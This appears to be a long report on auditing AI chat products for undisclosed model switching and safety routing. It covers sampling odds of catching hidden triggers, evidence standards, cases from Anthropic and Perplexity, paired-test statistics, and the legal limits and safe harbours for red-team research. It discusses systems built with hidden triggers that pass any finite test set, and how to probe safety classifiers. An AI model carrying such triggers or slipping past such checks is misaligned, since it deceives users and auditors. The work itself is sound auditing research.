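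The theorem is less worrying for an intervention that is supposed to leave most answers unchanged. If a system gave the same replies as the advertised model to every possible input, its answers would be no worse for users. The practical danger is a system that matches the advertised model on the prompts a researcher tries but differs on others, like the one with the hidden trigger. The researcher then needs to know how likely her prompts were to include one where the replies differ.

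### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a trigger fires on a share p of the relevant prompts, and the researcher draws n of them independently. Each prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and she sends 300 prompts, the result is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The table gives the result for other rates, and its last row uses Anthropic's traffic estimate for Fable 5.

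| Share of prompts that fire the trigger | Chance that 300 prompts all miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 91% | 9,985 |

The calculation assumes that she recognises every hit. If only half the hits produce a difference she can see, p is effectively 0.5%, and the chance of finding nothing in 300 prompts rises from 4.9% to 22%. If no hit produces a visible difference, she will find nothing however many prompts she sends.

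It also assumes that the prompts are independent. Researchers often write a few questions and reword each one many times, but a classifier may treat all the versions alike. In the extreme case, 300 prompts made by wording 30 questions ten ways count as only 30 independent prompts, and the chance of missing a trigger that fires on 1% of prompts is 74%. Covering more subjects would help more than adding wordings.

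If a tester sends 300 suitable prompts and finds nothing, she can say that a visible trigger with a rate of 1% or more would probably have shown up. This doesn't prove that no trigger exists, because 300 prompts would usually miss one with a rate of 0.03%. Su and colleagues prove that for any finite set of test prompts, there is an altered system that passes all of them.

The result also applies only to the kind of prompt she sampled. If the rule depends on the account's history, 300 prompts from one account sample only one such history.

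## When does an observation justify the conclusion drawn from it?

When a researcher records a switch, that observation can seem to support anything from "this field names another model" to "the company is deceiving its customers". The table lists, in order, six claims an auditor might make. For each, it gives the evidence needed beyond what the earlier claims required, and the main rival explanation.

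| Claim | Extra evidence needed | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A field names model B | The saved reply, as it arrived from the server | The field came from the browser, or a relay changed it |
| Model B answered | A sign that doesn't depend on the field, such as token counts, a bill or a fingerprint | A stale or wrong label |
| The message's content caused the switch | Repeated comparisons of messages that differ in one feature | Load, a usage limit, an experiment group or chance |
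| A safety classifier caused it | A policy category, a notice or a statement from the provider about this kind of switch | Routing by length or difficulty |
| The rule covers a whole class of content | Many varied examples from several writers, and similar messages outside the class | One word that the test messages share |
| The provider meant to hide it | Internal documents, an admission, or a false label left in place after staff knew of it | A software fault, or a notice that nobody built |

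The claim about hiding doesn't depend on the three above it. A company could deliberately hide a switch that it made to save money, with no classifier involved.

### From a label to a cause

A wrong label can look like a switch to another model. In *Claude models turning to GPT 5.1?*, hurmuli described a chatbot that was set to Claude Sonnet 4.6 while the dashboard listed GPT 5.1. Staff at Pickaxe, which hosted the bot, replied that they could use Claude without trouble and that the log view was showing the wrong name. They later said the problem should be fixed. hurmuli had also tried a Grok model, which the dashboard named correctly, so the labels weren't wrong for every model. A bill from Anthropic or token counts would have been better evidence than the dashboard or the staff's assurance.

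A user in *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, the Google forum thread about Antigravity, tried to identify the model without relying on its label by comparing knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which models' training data end. The model that Antigravity called Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave April 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API gave January 2025. Using the API as a reference was a good idea, but a cutoff date is still a self-report, which Antigravity's system prompt could have changed. Asking both services many times about events between the two dates, with web search off, would have tested what each model knew.

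Usage limits are a common alternative explanation for apparent safety routing. In *Three possible bugs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying subscriber reported that requests for a Pro model in ChatGPT appeared to go to GPT-5.5 mini. The subscriber tested this by sending only "Hi", which is unlikely to trigger safety routing, and immediately reached the usage limit. ChatGPT has previously moved users to smaller models when they reached their limits, so a used-up allowance could explain both observations. The subscriber sensibly left open whether this was expected behaviour, an account problem or a bug.

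Evidence that a message's content affects routing doesn't prove that a safety classifier was responsible. OpenAI's router also responds to complexity, and a message about grief may be longer or harder to answer than a request for a recipe. A researcher can test this by comparing sensitive messages with non-sensitive ones that are equally long and difficult. If the provider includes a policy category in the response, that would settle the question faster.

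To claim that a routing rule covers grief in general, a tester needs to send messages about grief that avoid the usual words, and messages that use those words but aren't about grief, such as "my phone died". If the product reroutes messages containing "died" whether or not they are about grief, and reroutes no others, the tester has found a keyword rule.

Likewise, a finding about one part of a product may not apply to another. *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reports a mismatch in the chat attached to Cursor's documentation and asks whether the editor does the same. The question is fair, but the post's full title already includes the claim that Cursor "quietly downgrades models". The documentation chat may use a different model from the editor, so only a test in the editor could support that claim.

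### Anthropic's server faults

In August 2025, a growing number of Claude users complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic fixed several faults and described them on its status page. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) noted that the company was directly addressing accusations against it. On September 17, Anthropic published its full explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which attributes the worse answers to three overlapping faults and denies that the company ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

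One was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a million-token context window. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anyone who suspected that Anthropic was sending requests somewhere unusual was right, but would have been wrong to infer that it was doing so to save money.

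Another fault made some servers pick tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Some fingerprinting methods look for answers the reference model never gives. Here the correct model gave such answers, so a researcher using one of these methods could easily have concluded that another company's model was answering.

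The remaining fault came from a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for its chips. It sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. This could depend on which operations ran just before or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Knowing when these faults began and which platforms they affected could have helped outsiders distinguish them from deliberate throttling. If Anthropic had been saving capacity, we would expect answers to get worse when demand was high and recover when it fell. Instead, the faults began with particular updates, affected particular models and had little effect on other companies' platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. But the pattern would have been hard to see in a small test. Anthropic's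 own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The account comes from the company under suspicion, and outsiders can't verify its denial of throttling. But it gives dates, models, rates and an explanation of the code, so people with old records can check parts of it. The account shows that the complaints could have arisen without a deliberate policy, but it doesn't rule one out.

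#### The complaints of spring 2026

The complaints returned the following spring. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. In a widely shared post, a senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering".

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes:

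- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product, and reversed it on April 7.
- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug then cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
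- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic's intent differed for each change. It deliberately lowered the default effort level and announced it. The forgetfulness was an accident. Anthropic deliberately wrote the instruction about length but says it didn't foresee the harm. It also says it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with the first change only if a default setting isn't part of the model. Many users wouldn't make that distinction, since most kept the default and got less reasoning.

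Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post with the same title as Anthropic's, concluded that the complaints had a real basis but that the models were not the cause. The API was unaffected, so a researcher who compared it with Claude Code might have found a difference and wrongly reported that Claude Code was using a different model. A failed attempt to reproduce the problem would not have proved the users wrong either. Anthropic itself couldn't reproduce the forgetfulness at first because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

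### Perplexity's wrong model names

Perplexity lets paying users choose among models from several developers. In August 2025, a user called freakynit asked in another *Ask HN* thread whether the company was cheating, because the answers to simple programming questions were poor and the supposed GPT-5 didn't identify itself as GPT-5. Within a few replies, freakynit suggested that Perplexity was running a cost-cutting experiment on users in India, where the phone company Airtel had given away subscriptions. Another commenter objected that these were assumptions "without empirical data". The experiment was possible, but nobody in the thread had compared accounts in India with accounts elsewhere.

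Better evidence appeared in November. remio reports that subscribers who selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the names of cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, in their network traffic while the page still displayed Sonnet. On November 22, MaxScorpy (2025) published *Perplexity Model Watcher*, a script that fetches a conversation's data and compares two fields, `display_model` and `user_selected_model`. Reading both names from one record removes the risk of comparing a request with the wrong reply. But the script compares only labels, so it can't show which model wrote the text.

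Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, then confirmed part of the complaint. According to remio's *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, he said that Perplexity sometimes uses a fallback model when demand for the chosen model peaks, when that model returns an error, or after prolonged heavy use, to prevent fraud. He said the bug was that an icon below the answer showed the wrong model, and that the team had fixed it and would try out banners to make the switches clearer.

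His explanation therefore supports the claim that another model sometimes answered. It doesn't support the claim that the content of messages caused the switches, which he attributed to load, errors and heavy use. Calling the whole affair a bug would be wrong, because Perplexity designed the fallback and he used the word only for the icon.

Whether Perplexity meant to hide the switches is harder to judge. Users argued that a genuine bug wouldn't always favour the cheaper model, but we would expect that pattern with or without an intention to deceive, because a company short of capacity will naturally fall back to a smaller model, and people who receive a better model than they chose rarely complain. The history of the icon's code, or messages showing when staff learned the icon was wrong, would be much stronger evidence.

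The beSpacific post *Perplexity is giving you wrong answers on purpose* reposts the opening of a MakeUseOf article under that title. The passage says that Perplexity automatically downgraded chats without telling users. Even if that is true, it doesn't support the headline's claim that the company intended the answers to be wrong.

Suspicion about costs had other sources too. heise online's *Perplexity CEO denies rumors of financial bottlenecks and IPO* describes a rumour that the product switched to an automatic mode to save money. Android Authority's *Perplexity Pro users claim usage limits have been drastically cut* (2026) reports complaints that weekly limits on advanced models had shrunk without notice. A company's need to save money makes a cheaper fallback more plausible, but it doesn't establish what happened to a particular message.

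Srinivas's reference to heavy use should also worry auditors, because an auditor who sends hundreds of test questions in an afternoon is a heavy user and could cause the fallback she is trying to measure.

### Designing a comparison

To test whether content causes a switch, the researcher writes pairs of messages that differ in one feature. For emotional wording, a pair might be:

- "I read this chapter on the train. Please summarise it."
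- "I cried over this chapter on the train. Please summarise it."

Both messages ask for the same thing at about the same length, and neither contains a name or refers to an earlier reply. If she added a sentence of praise to only one of them, she would be testing length as well as emotion. She also includes some pairs of identical messages to learn how often the product treats the same message differently for no visible reason.

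The researcher sends each message in a new conversation, with memory and personal instructions turned off where the product allows it, because routing can persist within a conversation. During Anthropic's server fault, for example, follow-ups tended to go to the same wrong server. Some routing rules may also persist across conversations. If an emotional message flags the account for an hour, the neutral message sent afterwards may be rerouted too, and the researcher will underestimate how much the emotional wording affects routing. To avoid this, she can wait longer between messages or use two accounts, swapping which one gets the emotional wording from pair to pair.

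The tester sends the two messages in each pair close together and tosses a coin to decide which goes first. Suppose she had instead tested Claude Sonnet 4 with 20 emotional messages in the worst hour of August 31, 2025, and 20 neutral ones on a day when the original error rate applied. At the error rates Anthropic reported, about three of the emotional messages and probably none of the neutral ones would have gone to the wrong servers, because of when she sent them rather than how they were worded.

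Testing with several accounts over several days helps guard against other misleading results. Providers try out features on groups of accounts, so a result from one account may apply only to that group. A result from one day may reflect an outage. Each account should receive both kinds of message, since otherwise a difference between accounts would look like an effect of the wording.

Repeated trials show how consistent the product is, but five repeats of one pair don't count as five pairs, because they share the same wording and one odd phrase could produce the same result every time. A simple solution is to decide in advance how to reduce the repeats to one result per pair, and to spend any spare effort on writing new pairs.

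Before collecting data, the investigator writes down what counts as a switch, how many pairs she will send, which test she will use and when she will stop. Without such a plan, she can easily mistake a chance difference for evidence of a switch. If she tests ten features that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. She can still explore the data for unplanned patterns, but she should check them with new messages.

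She then removes any secrets and publishes the plan, the messages and the raw records, including every pair that showed no difference. Another researcher can use them to check the count or look for a rival explanation she missed.

### Twenty matched pairs

Suppose the researcher sends 20 pairs and the product reroutes only the emotional message in 12 of them, only the neutral message in one, and both or neither in the other seven.

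| | Neutral message rerouted | Neutral message not rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotional message rerouted** | Some of the 7 | 12 |
| **Emotional message not rerouted** | 1 | The rest of the 7 |

McNemar's test is a standard way to analyse such pairs. It uses only the 13 pairs in which the results differ. If the wording made no difference, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, with the emotional and the neutral message equally likely to be the rerouted one. Thirteen tosses can come out in 2^13 = 8,192 ways. Thirteen of those have exactly 12 heads and one has 13. Doubling the total to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives

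p = 2 × (13 + 1) / 8,192 ≈ 0.003

If wording had no effect, a result at least this lopsided would occur about three times in a thousand. That is strong evidence that the emotional wording made rerouting more likely in this experiment. But the calculation compares the result only with coin tosses, so it doesn't show that the researcher's explanation has a 99.7% chance of being correct. It can't rule out that the emotional messages also differed in some other way.

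With one differing pair, the same calculation gives p = 2 × 1/2 = 1, so a single pair like the one in Lex's paper can't count as statistical evidence under this test. Five differing pairs that all go the same way give p ≈ 0.06, and six give p ≈ 0.03. Getting below the usual 5% threshold therefore requires at least six differing pairs, and more if some go the other way.

The test ignores the seven pairs in which both messages had the same outcome, but readers need to know what that outcome was. If the product rerouted both messages in all seven, it rerouted 95% of the emotional messages and 40% of the neutral ones. If it rerouted neither, the rates were 60% and 5%. The p-value and the 55-percentage-point gap are the same in both cases, but a product that reroutes 40% of neutral messages evidently reacts to something besides emotion.

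The result also depends on the pairs being independent. If the 12 reroutings had all happened in three long conversations, each of which stayed on the second model after one switch, the researcher would have closer to three independent results than 12. Three out of three gives p = 0.25.

### Why about half of a detector's alarms can be false

Tests of the answers themselves, such as fingerprinting, sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose a product reroutes 1% of its answers and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the ordinary answers. Out of 10,000 answers:

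- The product rerouted 100, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- The other 9,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 99 of them.

Only 95 of the 194 alarms are true, or about 49%. In general, if r is the share of answers rerouted, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

The same detector does much better when rerouting is common, and much worse when it is rare.

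| Share of answers rerouted | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

A researcher who publishes one flagged answer as proof would therefore be wrong about half the time in the 1% case. But she could be confident from the total number of alarms that the product rerouted some answers, even without knowing which ones. Without any rerouting, she would expect about 100 alarms in 10,000 answers, give or take 20, so 194 is far too many to be chance.

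But that confidence depends on the 1% false alarm rate being correct. If the true rate were 1.94%, she would expect 194 alarms with no rerouting. Wang and colleagues found that hidden system prompts can raise the false alarm rate far more than that, so she has to measure it under conditions close to those of the real product.

A second test can help pick out the true alarms if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and one of the 99 false ones. If both tests react to unusual phrasing, the second would confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

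### What volunteers' reports can show

Auditors often ask users to send in their own captures, because volunteers have older accounts, live in different countries and ask about subjects a researcher wouldn't think to test. But people who already suspect a switch are the most likely to respond.

Suppose a product has 100,000 users and 1,000 of them have experienced a switch. If 20% of those users and 0.2% of everyone else respond to a researcher's appeal for reports, she receives 200 reports from affected users and 198 from the others. About half of her volunteers have experienced a switch, compared with 1% of all users, and a larger appeal would produce more reports with the same error.

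MaxScorpy's script had 164 installations on the site that hosts it. If everyone who installed it had reported a mismatch, the reports would have shown that mismatches happened on many accounts, but not what share of Perplexity's subscribers received a cheaper model. This is because people who trust the label have little reason to install a script to check it.

A researcher can get a better estimate by recruiting people before mentioning routing, giving everyone the same prompts and schedule, and counting the sessions with no apparent routing. This removes some of the bias, although people who agree to record their traffic will still differ from typical users. If she can't recruit this way, she can report the result as a share of the volunteers without generalizing to other users.

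Volunteers' reports are more useful for finding a cause than for estimating a rate. Anthropic said in 2025 that users' reports of specific changes and examples had helped it isolate the faults. In 2026, it credited the discovery of the problems to people who had used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples. A dated prompt with its complete response helps such an investigation more than many statements that the model feels worse.

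### Using a language model to interpret the logs

A session log can run to thousands of lines, so users paste it into a chatbot and ask what it means. The chatbot may fluently explain a field such as `safety_route` with no information beyond its name. A leading question such as "Where does this log show that they downgraded me?" makes this worse, because the user has already told the model what to find.

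Using the model to search is safer than using it to decide what happened. The researcher can ask it for a list of every field that contains a model name, with line numbers, and then check each one in the original file. She can also have it write a short program that extracts the fields, because other people can read and rerun the program. She should paste only the redacted copy.

An investigator can check a model's interpretation of a log by giving it a log from an ordinary session, with the same question, to see whether it finds safety routing there too. She can also replace `safety_route` in the original log with a meaningless name such as `field_17`. If the explanation then disappears, it was based only on the English words in the name.

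Language models can also sort large numbers of messages by subject, as DeepSeek V3.1 did for Lex. The sorting model should receive only the messages, not the names of the models that answered them. If its input shows which messages the product rerouted, it may label those as more emotional, and the researcher will then find that emotional messages are rerouted more often even if they are not. She should write the categories before looking at the results, and ask at least two people to label a sample without seeing the model's labels, so that she can report how often the labels agree.

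## Is this research lawful and ethical?

A researcher who records her own account's traffic on her own device usually runs little legal risk. The risk grows if she reverse-engineers the client, bypasses a technical lock or sends hundreds of messages by script. Even then, she is more likely to lose her account than to face prosecution. Laws differ between countries and courts have decided few cases about AI products, so anyone planning more than passive recording should ask a lawyer first.

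| Act | Main legal question | Likeliest consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one's own traffic | Does the capture include anyone else's communications? | Probably none |
| Decompiling the client | Do the contract and copyright law allow it? | A closed account, possibly a civil claim |
| Getting round a technical protection | Does it break computer-access or anti-circumvention law? | A closed account or a lawsuit; in serious cases a prosecution |
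| Sending automated or policy-violating prompts | Does the contract allow it, and is the requested content itself legal? | A warning or a suspended account |

### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and the US version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) all restrict the methods an auditor might use, though in different words. OpenAI's terms took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic's on October 8, 2025, and Google's on July 30, 2026.

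| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | No attempt to "discover the source code or underlying components", unless the law forbids this restriction | No decompiling or otherwise reducing the services "to human-readable form", with a similar exception | None "to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information", except as the law allows |
| Automation | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | No "automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission | No automated access that violates a page's machine-readable instructions |
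| Safeguards | No bypassing of "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No bypassing of "our systems or protective measures" | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside Google's own testing programmes |

OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Business customers and developers who use the API have other agreements, and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* contains similar bans.

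None of the clauses in the table mentions looking at network traffic. A browser's network panel shows users what the provider sent them, and it's hard to see how reading it would bypass a safeguard. But OpenAI's clause covers its "models, algorithms, or systems", so the company could argue that working out a router's rule from many captures is an attempt to discover an algorithm. Anthropic's clause more clearly covers static inspection, because extracting compressed JavaScript from a client and reformatting it makes it more readable to humans.

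Some less obvious clauses in the terms of service affect the study designs described earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users from sharing their accounts, so a researcher who wants to compare a new account with a volunteer's older one should have the volunteer send the messages. Google bans fake accounts, and OpenAI requires accurate registration details, so inventing a dozen users to test account-level rules would break both companies' terms.

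Anthropic also bans conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this clause could cover an accurate report that embarrasses the company. A court might well reject that reading, but a researcher whose other work depends on Claude would still have to consider it.

Terms that limit automation may be the greatest practical obstacle. A developer can send thousands of prompts through an API, but the API may not use the same router as the consumer app. In the app, one person can type the 40 messages for a test of 20 matched pairs in an afternoon, but not the roughly 10,000 needed for a good chance of hitting a trigger that fires on 0.03% of messages. A researcher who follows the terms can therefore study common triggers in the app but will almost certainly miss rare ones.

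### When does breaking the terms become a crime?

Breaking a contract is normally a civil matter. The provider can suspend the account and, in principle, claim damages or ask a court to order the user to stop. Anthropic also requires individual users to cover its losses from a breach of the terms, including reasonable legal fees. OpenAI and Google limit their comparable clauses to businesses and organisations.

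Account suspension is the most common threat. In 2024, PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* reported that OpenAI had warned users who asked about the hidden reasoning of its o1 models that they could lose access if they did it again. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside received a warning in the chat after telling the model *not* to reveal anything about its "reasoning trace". An automated check for the phrase would explain this, and such a check could easily flag an auditor who asks a model about its own routing.

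The main US law on computer crime is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and "exceeding authorized access", and it allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether someone exceeds authorised access merely by breaking a website's rules.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) narrowly. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. Under this reading, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.

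A researcher who reads a model name that an AI provider's server sent to her browser in reply to her own message hasn't entered a closed part of the server. Her position would be very different if she used an internal address from the client's code to request another customer's records. The Court left open whether a contract can put an area off limits or only technical barriers can, so the decision doesn't settle every case about terms of service.

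*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to auditing. Academics wanted to test whether employment websites' algorithms discriminated by creating fictitious profiles, which would have broken the sites' terms. A federal district judge in Washington, DC concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms this way was not a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case because there was no longer a live dispute. The reasoning helps researchers, but a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one didn't prevent websites from closing such accounts.

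In May 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy that good-faith security research should not lead to CFAA charges. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition, which covers testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. A hidden switch between models may not be a security flaw, so a routing study could fall outside the definition. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from bringing charges under its own law.

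These authorities concern access to someone else's computer. Many countries also make it an offence to intercept other people's communications without consent, which is a problem if a researcher's proxy records a flatmate's messages on a shared device. Using a dedicated test device avoids this.

### Decompiling and technical protections

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Longpre and colleagues note that companies can sue under it, and that wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

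A proxy that relies on a certificate authority installed by the device's owner uses the device's own trust settings and doesn't bypass a protection in the provider's software. Removing certificate pinning from a phone app is riskier, because the researcher has to defeat a protection in the app. Whether pinning counts as a control on access to a copyrighted work is debatable, since its purpose is to secure a connection. Researchers can often avoid this question by studying the web version instead.

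Every three years, the US Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions from section 1201. One petition sought an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and the proposal later expanded to include other trustworthiness research. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress accepted the Office's recommendation to refuse the exemption. The Office found that the difficulties researchers described came from the companies' control of their online platforms rather than from the ban on circumvention.

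The refusal left AI researchers without a specific exemption until at least the next review, due in 2027. The existing exemption for security research remains, but a study of undisclosed routing may not qualify as security research. The Office's reasoning also supports Longpre and colleagues' point that a company can stop most outside testing by closing an account, without going to court.

The EU's 2009 Software Directive gives users a clearer right. Under Article 5(3), someone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works to find the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as they are entitled to do. Article 8 voids contract terms that remove this right. The right helps a researcher who runs Claude Code normally and watches what it does, even if the contract has a general ban on reverse engineering.

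The right covers the copy of the program on her device, not the provider's models and routers, and it doesn't oblige the provider to keep her account open. Article 6 governs decompiling separately and allows it mainly when it is indispensable for making another program work with the original. Decompiling a client to find out how it handles safety notices doesn't obviously meet that test.

Open-source clients avoid most of the problem. The licence for OpenAI's Codex command-line tool lets anyone read its code, but it gives no rights over the servers the tool connects to.

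### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues, who are AI researchers and lawyers, argued in March 2024 that companies' rules against misuse also deter people who test AI systems in the public interest. They reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during such research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so those cases are hard to check. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees.

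The group also collected informal accounts from colleagues. Some had chosen milder subjects to avoid trouble, and others had shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. The group acknowledges that these accounts come only from people who went ahead with such research, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred completely.

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. It treats their work as authorised under the CFAA, makes no DMCA claim and waives conflicting terms of service. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it wrongly suspended.

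Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers could not gain legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection. Longpre and colleagues also want someone other than the company to judge good faith, because Meta and Anthropic at that time reserved the decision for themselves.

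This answer works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A court can take months to examine someone's conduct, but a company that sees an account asking for attack code has to decide quickly, and the user may already have the code before an appeal is decided. Longpre and colleagues accept that a technical safe harbour may need advance review for this reason. But review takes staff, and if each company picks its own few partners, they may still leave out independent critics.

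A safe harbour could also leave nobody responsible for harm to a third party, for example if a tester published a stranger's private messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing that avoid this "liability gap" and apply only to auditors who follow established practices. A company's promise can cover only its own civil claims. It can't make illegal content legal to generate or prevent a prosecution.

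Most safe harbours in 2024 covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access. But OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Google's 2026 terms allow adversarial prompting within its own safety and bug testing programmes, which helps participants but not outsiders whose studies Google hasn't accepted. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of banned conduct contain no similar exception. A researcher who wants protection should therefore look for a separate research or disclosure policy and ask the company in writing whether it covers routing.

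Researchers who study routing often need less protection than other safety researchers, because they can record ordinary conversations without producing anything dangerous or defeating a safeguard. They need a safe harbour mainly when they test what triggers a cyber, biology or crisis classifier.

### Publishing triggers and simulating distress

Publishing exact triggers can help people misuse a product. If a researcher publishes 50 dangerous cyber requests and marks the ones that the classifier missed, she gives attackers a list of wordings that work. Anthropic made a related argument when it hid Fable 5's safeguard, saying that people can probe visible ones. But if auditors publish nothing specific, the public has to rely on the provider's account of how often its systems intervene and how many mistakes they make.

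A harmless message that the classifier wrongly flagged is usually safe to publish. The rerouted compliment to Nexus in Lex's study, for example, is almost useless to an attacker, and other researchers need the wording to repeat the test. A dangerous request that the classifier failed to flag is much more useful to an attacker, so the researcher should report it privately. She can still publish the subject and the number of failures.

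Someone in danger could use information about what triggers crisis routing to avoid a model that would respond with more care. Researchers have little reason to publish suicidal messages that stayed with the ordinary model, because reporting how many there were supports the same criticism.

Simulated distress can also do harm before the research is published. If people review flagged conversations, 100 invented emergencies could take their time away from real ones. Anthropic says it may train models on conversations flagged for safety review to get better at detecting harmful content, even when the user has opted out of training. Invented crises could therefore end up in its training data and affect later versions of the safeguard.

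A careful tester starts with emotional messages that contain no emergency, such as the pair about crying over a chapter. If she finds an effect there, she may not need to simulate a crisis. If she does need to, she should use as few messages as her statistical plan allows, and ideally ask the provider for a test account whose alerts staff can ignore. The provider may treat a known test account differently, though, so she has to weigh realism against the burden on the people who handle alerts.

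She should also avoid testing on an employer's or university's shared account. OpenAI can restrict a whole organisation when it can't tell individual users apart, so her tests could make colleagues lose access to a model.

### What routing records reveal about users

Deleting the text of conversations from logs before sharing them may not be enough to protect users' privacy. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) tested whether someone who sees only which model answered each request could infer what a user had asked about.

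Many companies send employees' AI requests through a gateway that records the model, the time and the caller for billing. Chen surveyed 11 gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six could keep such records with content logging turned off. Two, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, did so by default. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member could see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests.

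Chen then ran about 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations through openly available routers. Two of the routers, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, choose between a stronger, more expensive model and a weaker, cheaper one. Chen set each to send half of the non-sensitive requests to the stronger model, then measured how differently it routed requests on sensitive subjects.

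Since sensitive messages may be longer or shorter than others, Chen compared requests of similar length:

gap = share of the sensitive group sent to the strong model − Σ w(k) · s(k)

Here k is a range of message lengths, w(k) is the share of sensitive messages in that range, and s(k) is the share of non-sensitive messages in that range that went to the strong model. Suppose 80% of the sensitive messages are short and 20% are long, and the router sends 40% of short and 90% of long non-sensitive messages to the strong model. If routing depended only on length, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% of the sensitive messages would go to the strong model. If 31% actually do, the gap is −19 percentage points.

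| Subject of the request | Gap, RouteLLM | Gap, notdiamond-0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −19 points | −17 points |
| Self-harm | −19 points | −3 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Sexual content | +10 points | −5 points |
| Violence | +7 points | −5 points |
| Medical questions | −33 points | −15 points |

The harassment and self-harm figures cover only prompts that hadn't appeared in Chen's exploratory data. The planned analysis gave larger gaps for RouteLLM (−32 and −24 points), but 61% of its harassment requests repeated prompts from the exploratory data. Chen regards the smaller figures as more robust. The medical figures are less certain because the language models that labelled the medical questions failed Chen's accuracy check.

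#### From single requests to individual users

An observer can learn little about a person from a single choice of model, but more from many choices. Chen compared users who asked medical questions in at least 20% of their requests with users who asked none. After 20 requests, the number of times RouteLLM had chosen the strong model separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.71. Message length alone gave 0.54, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

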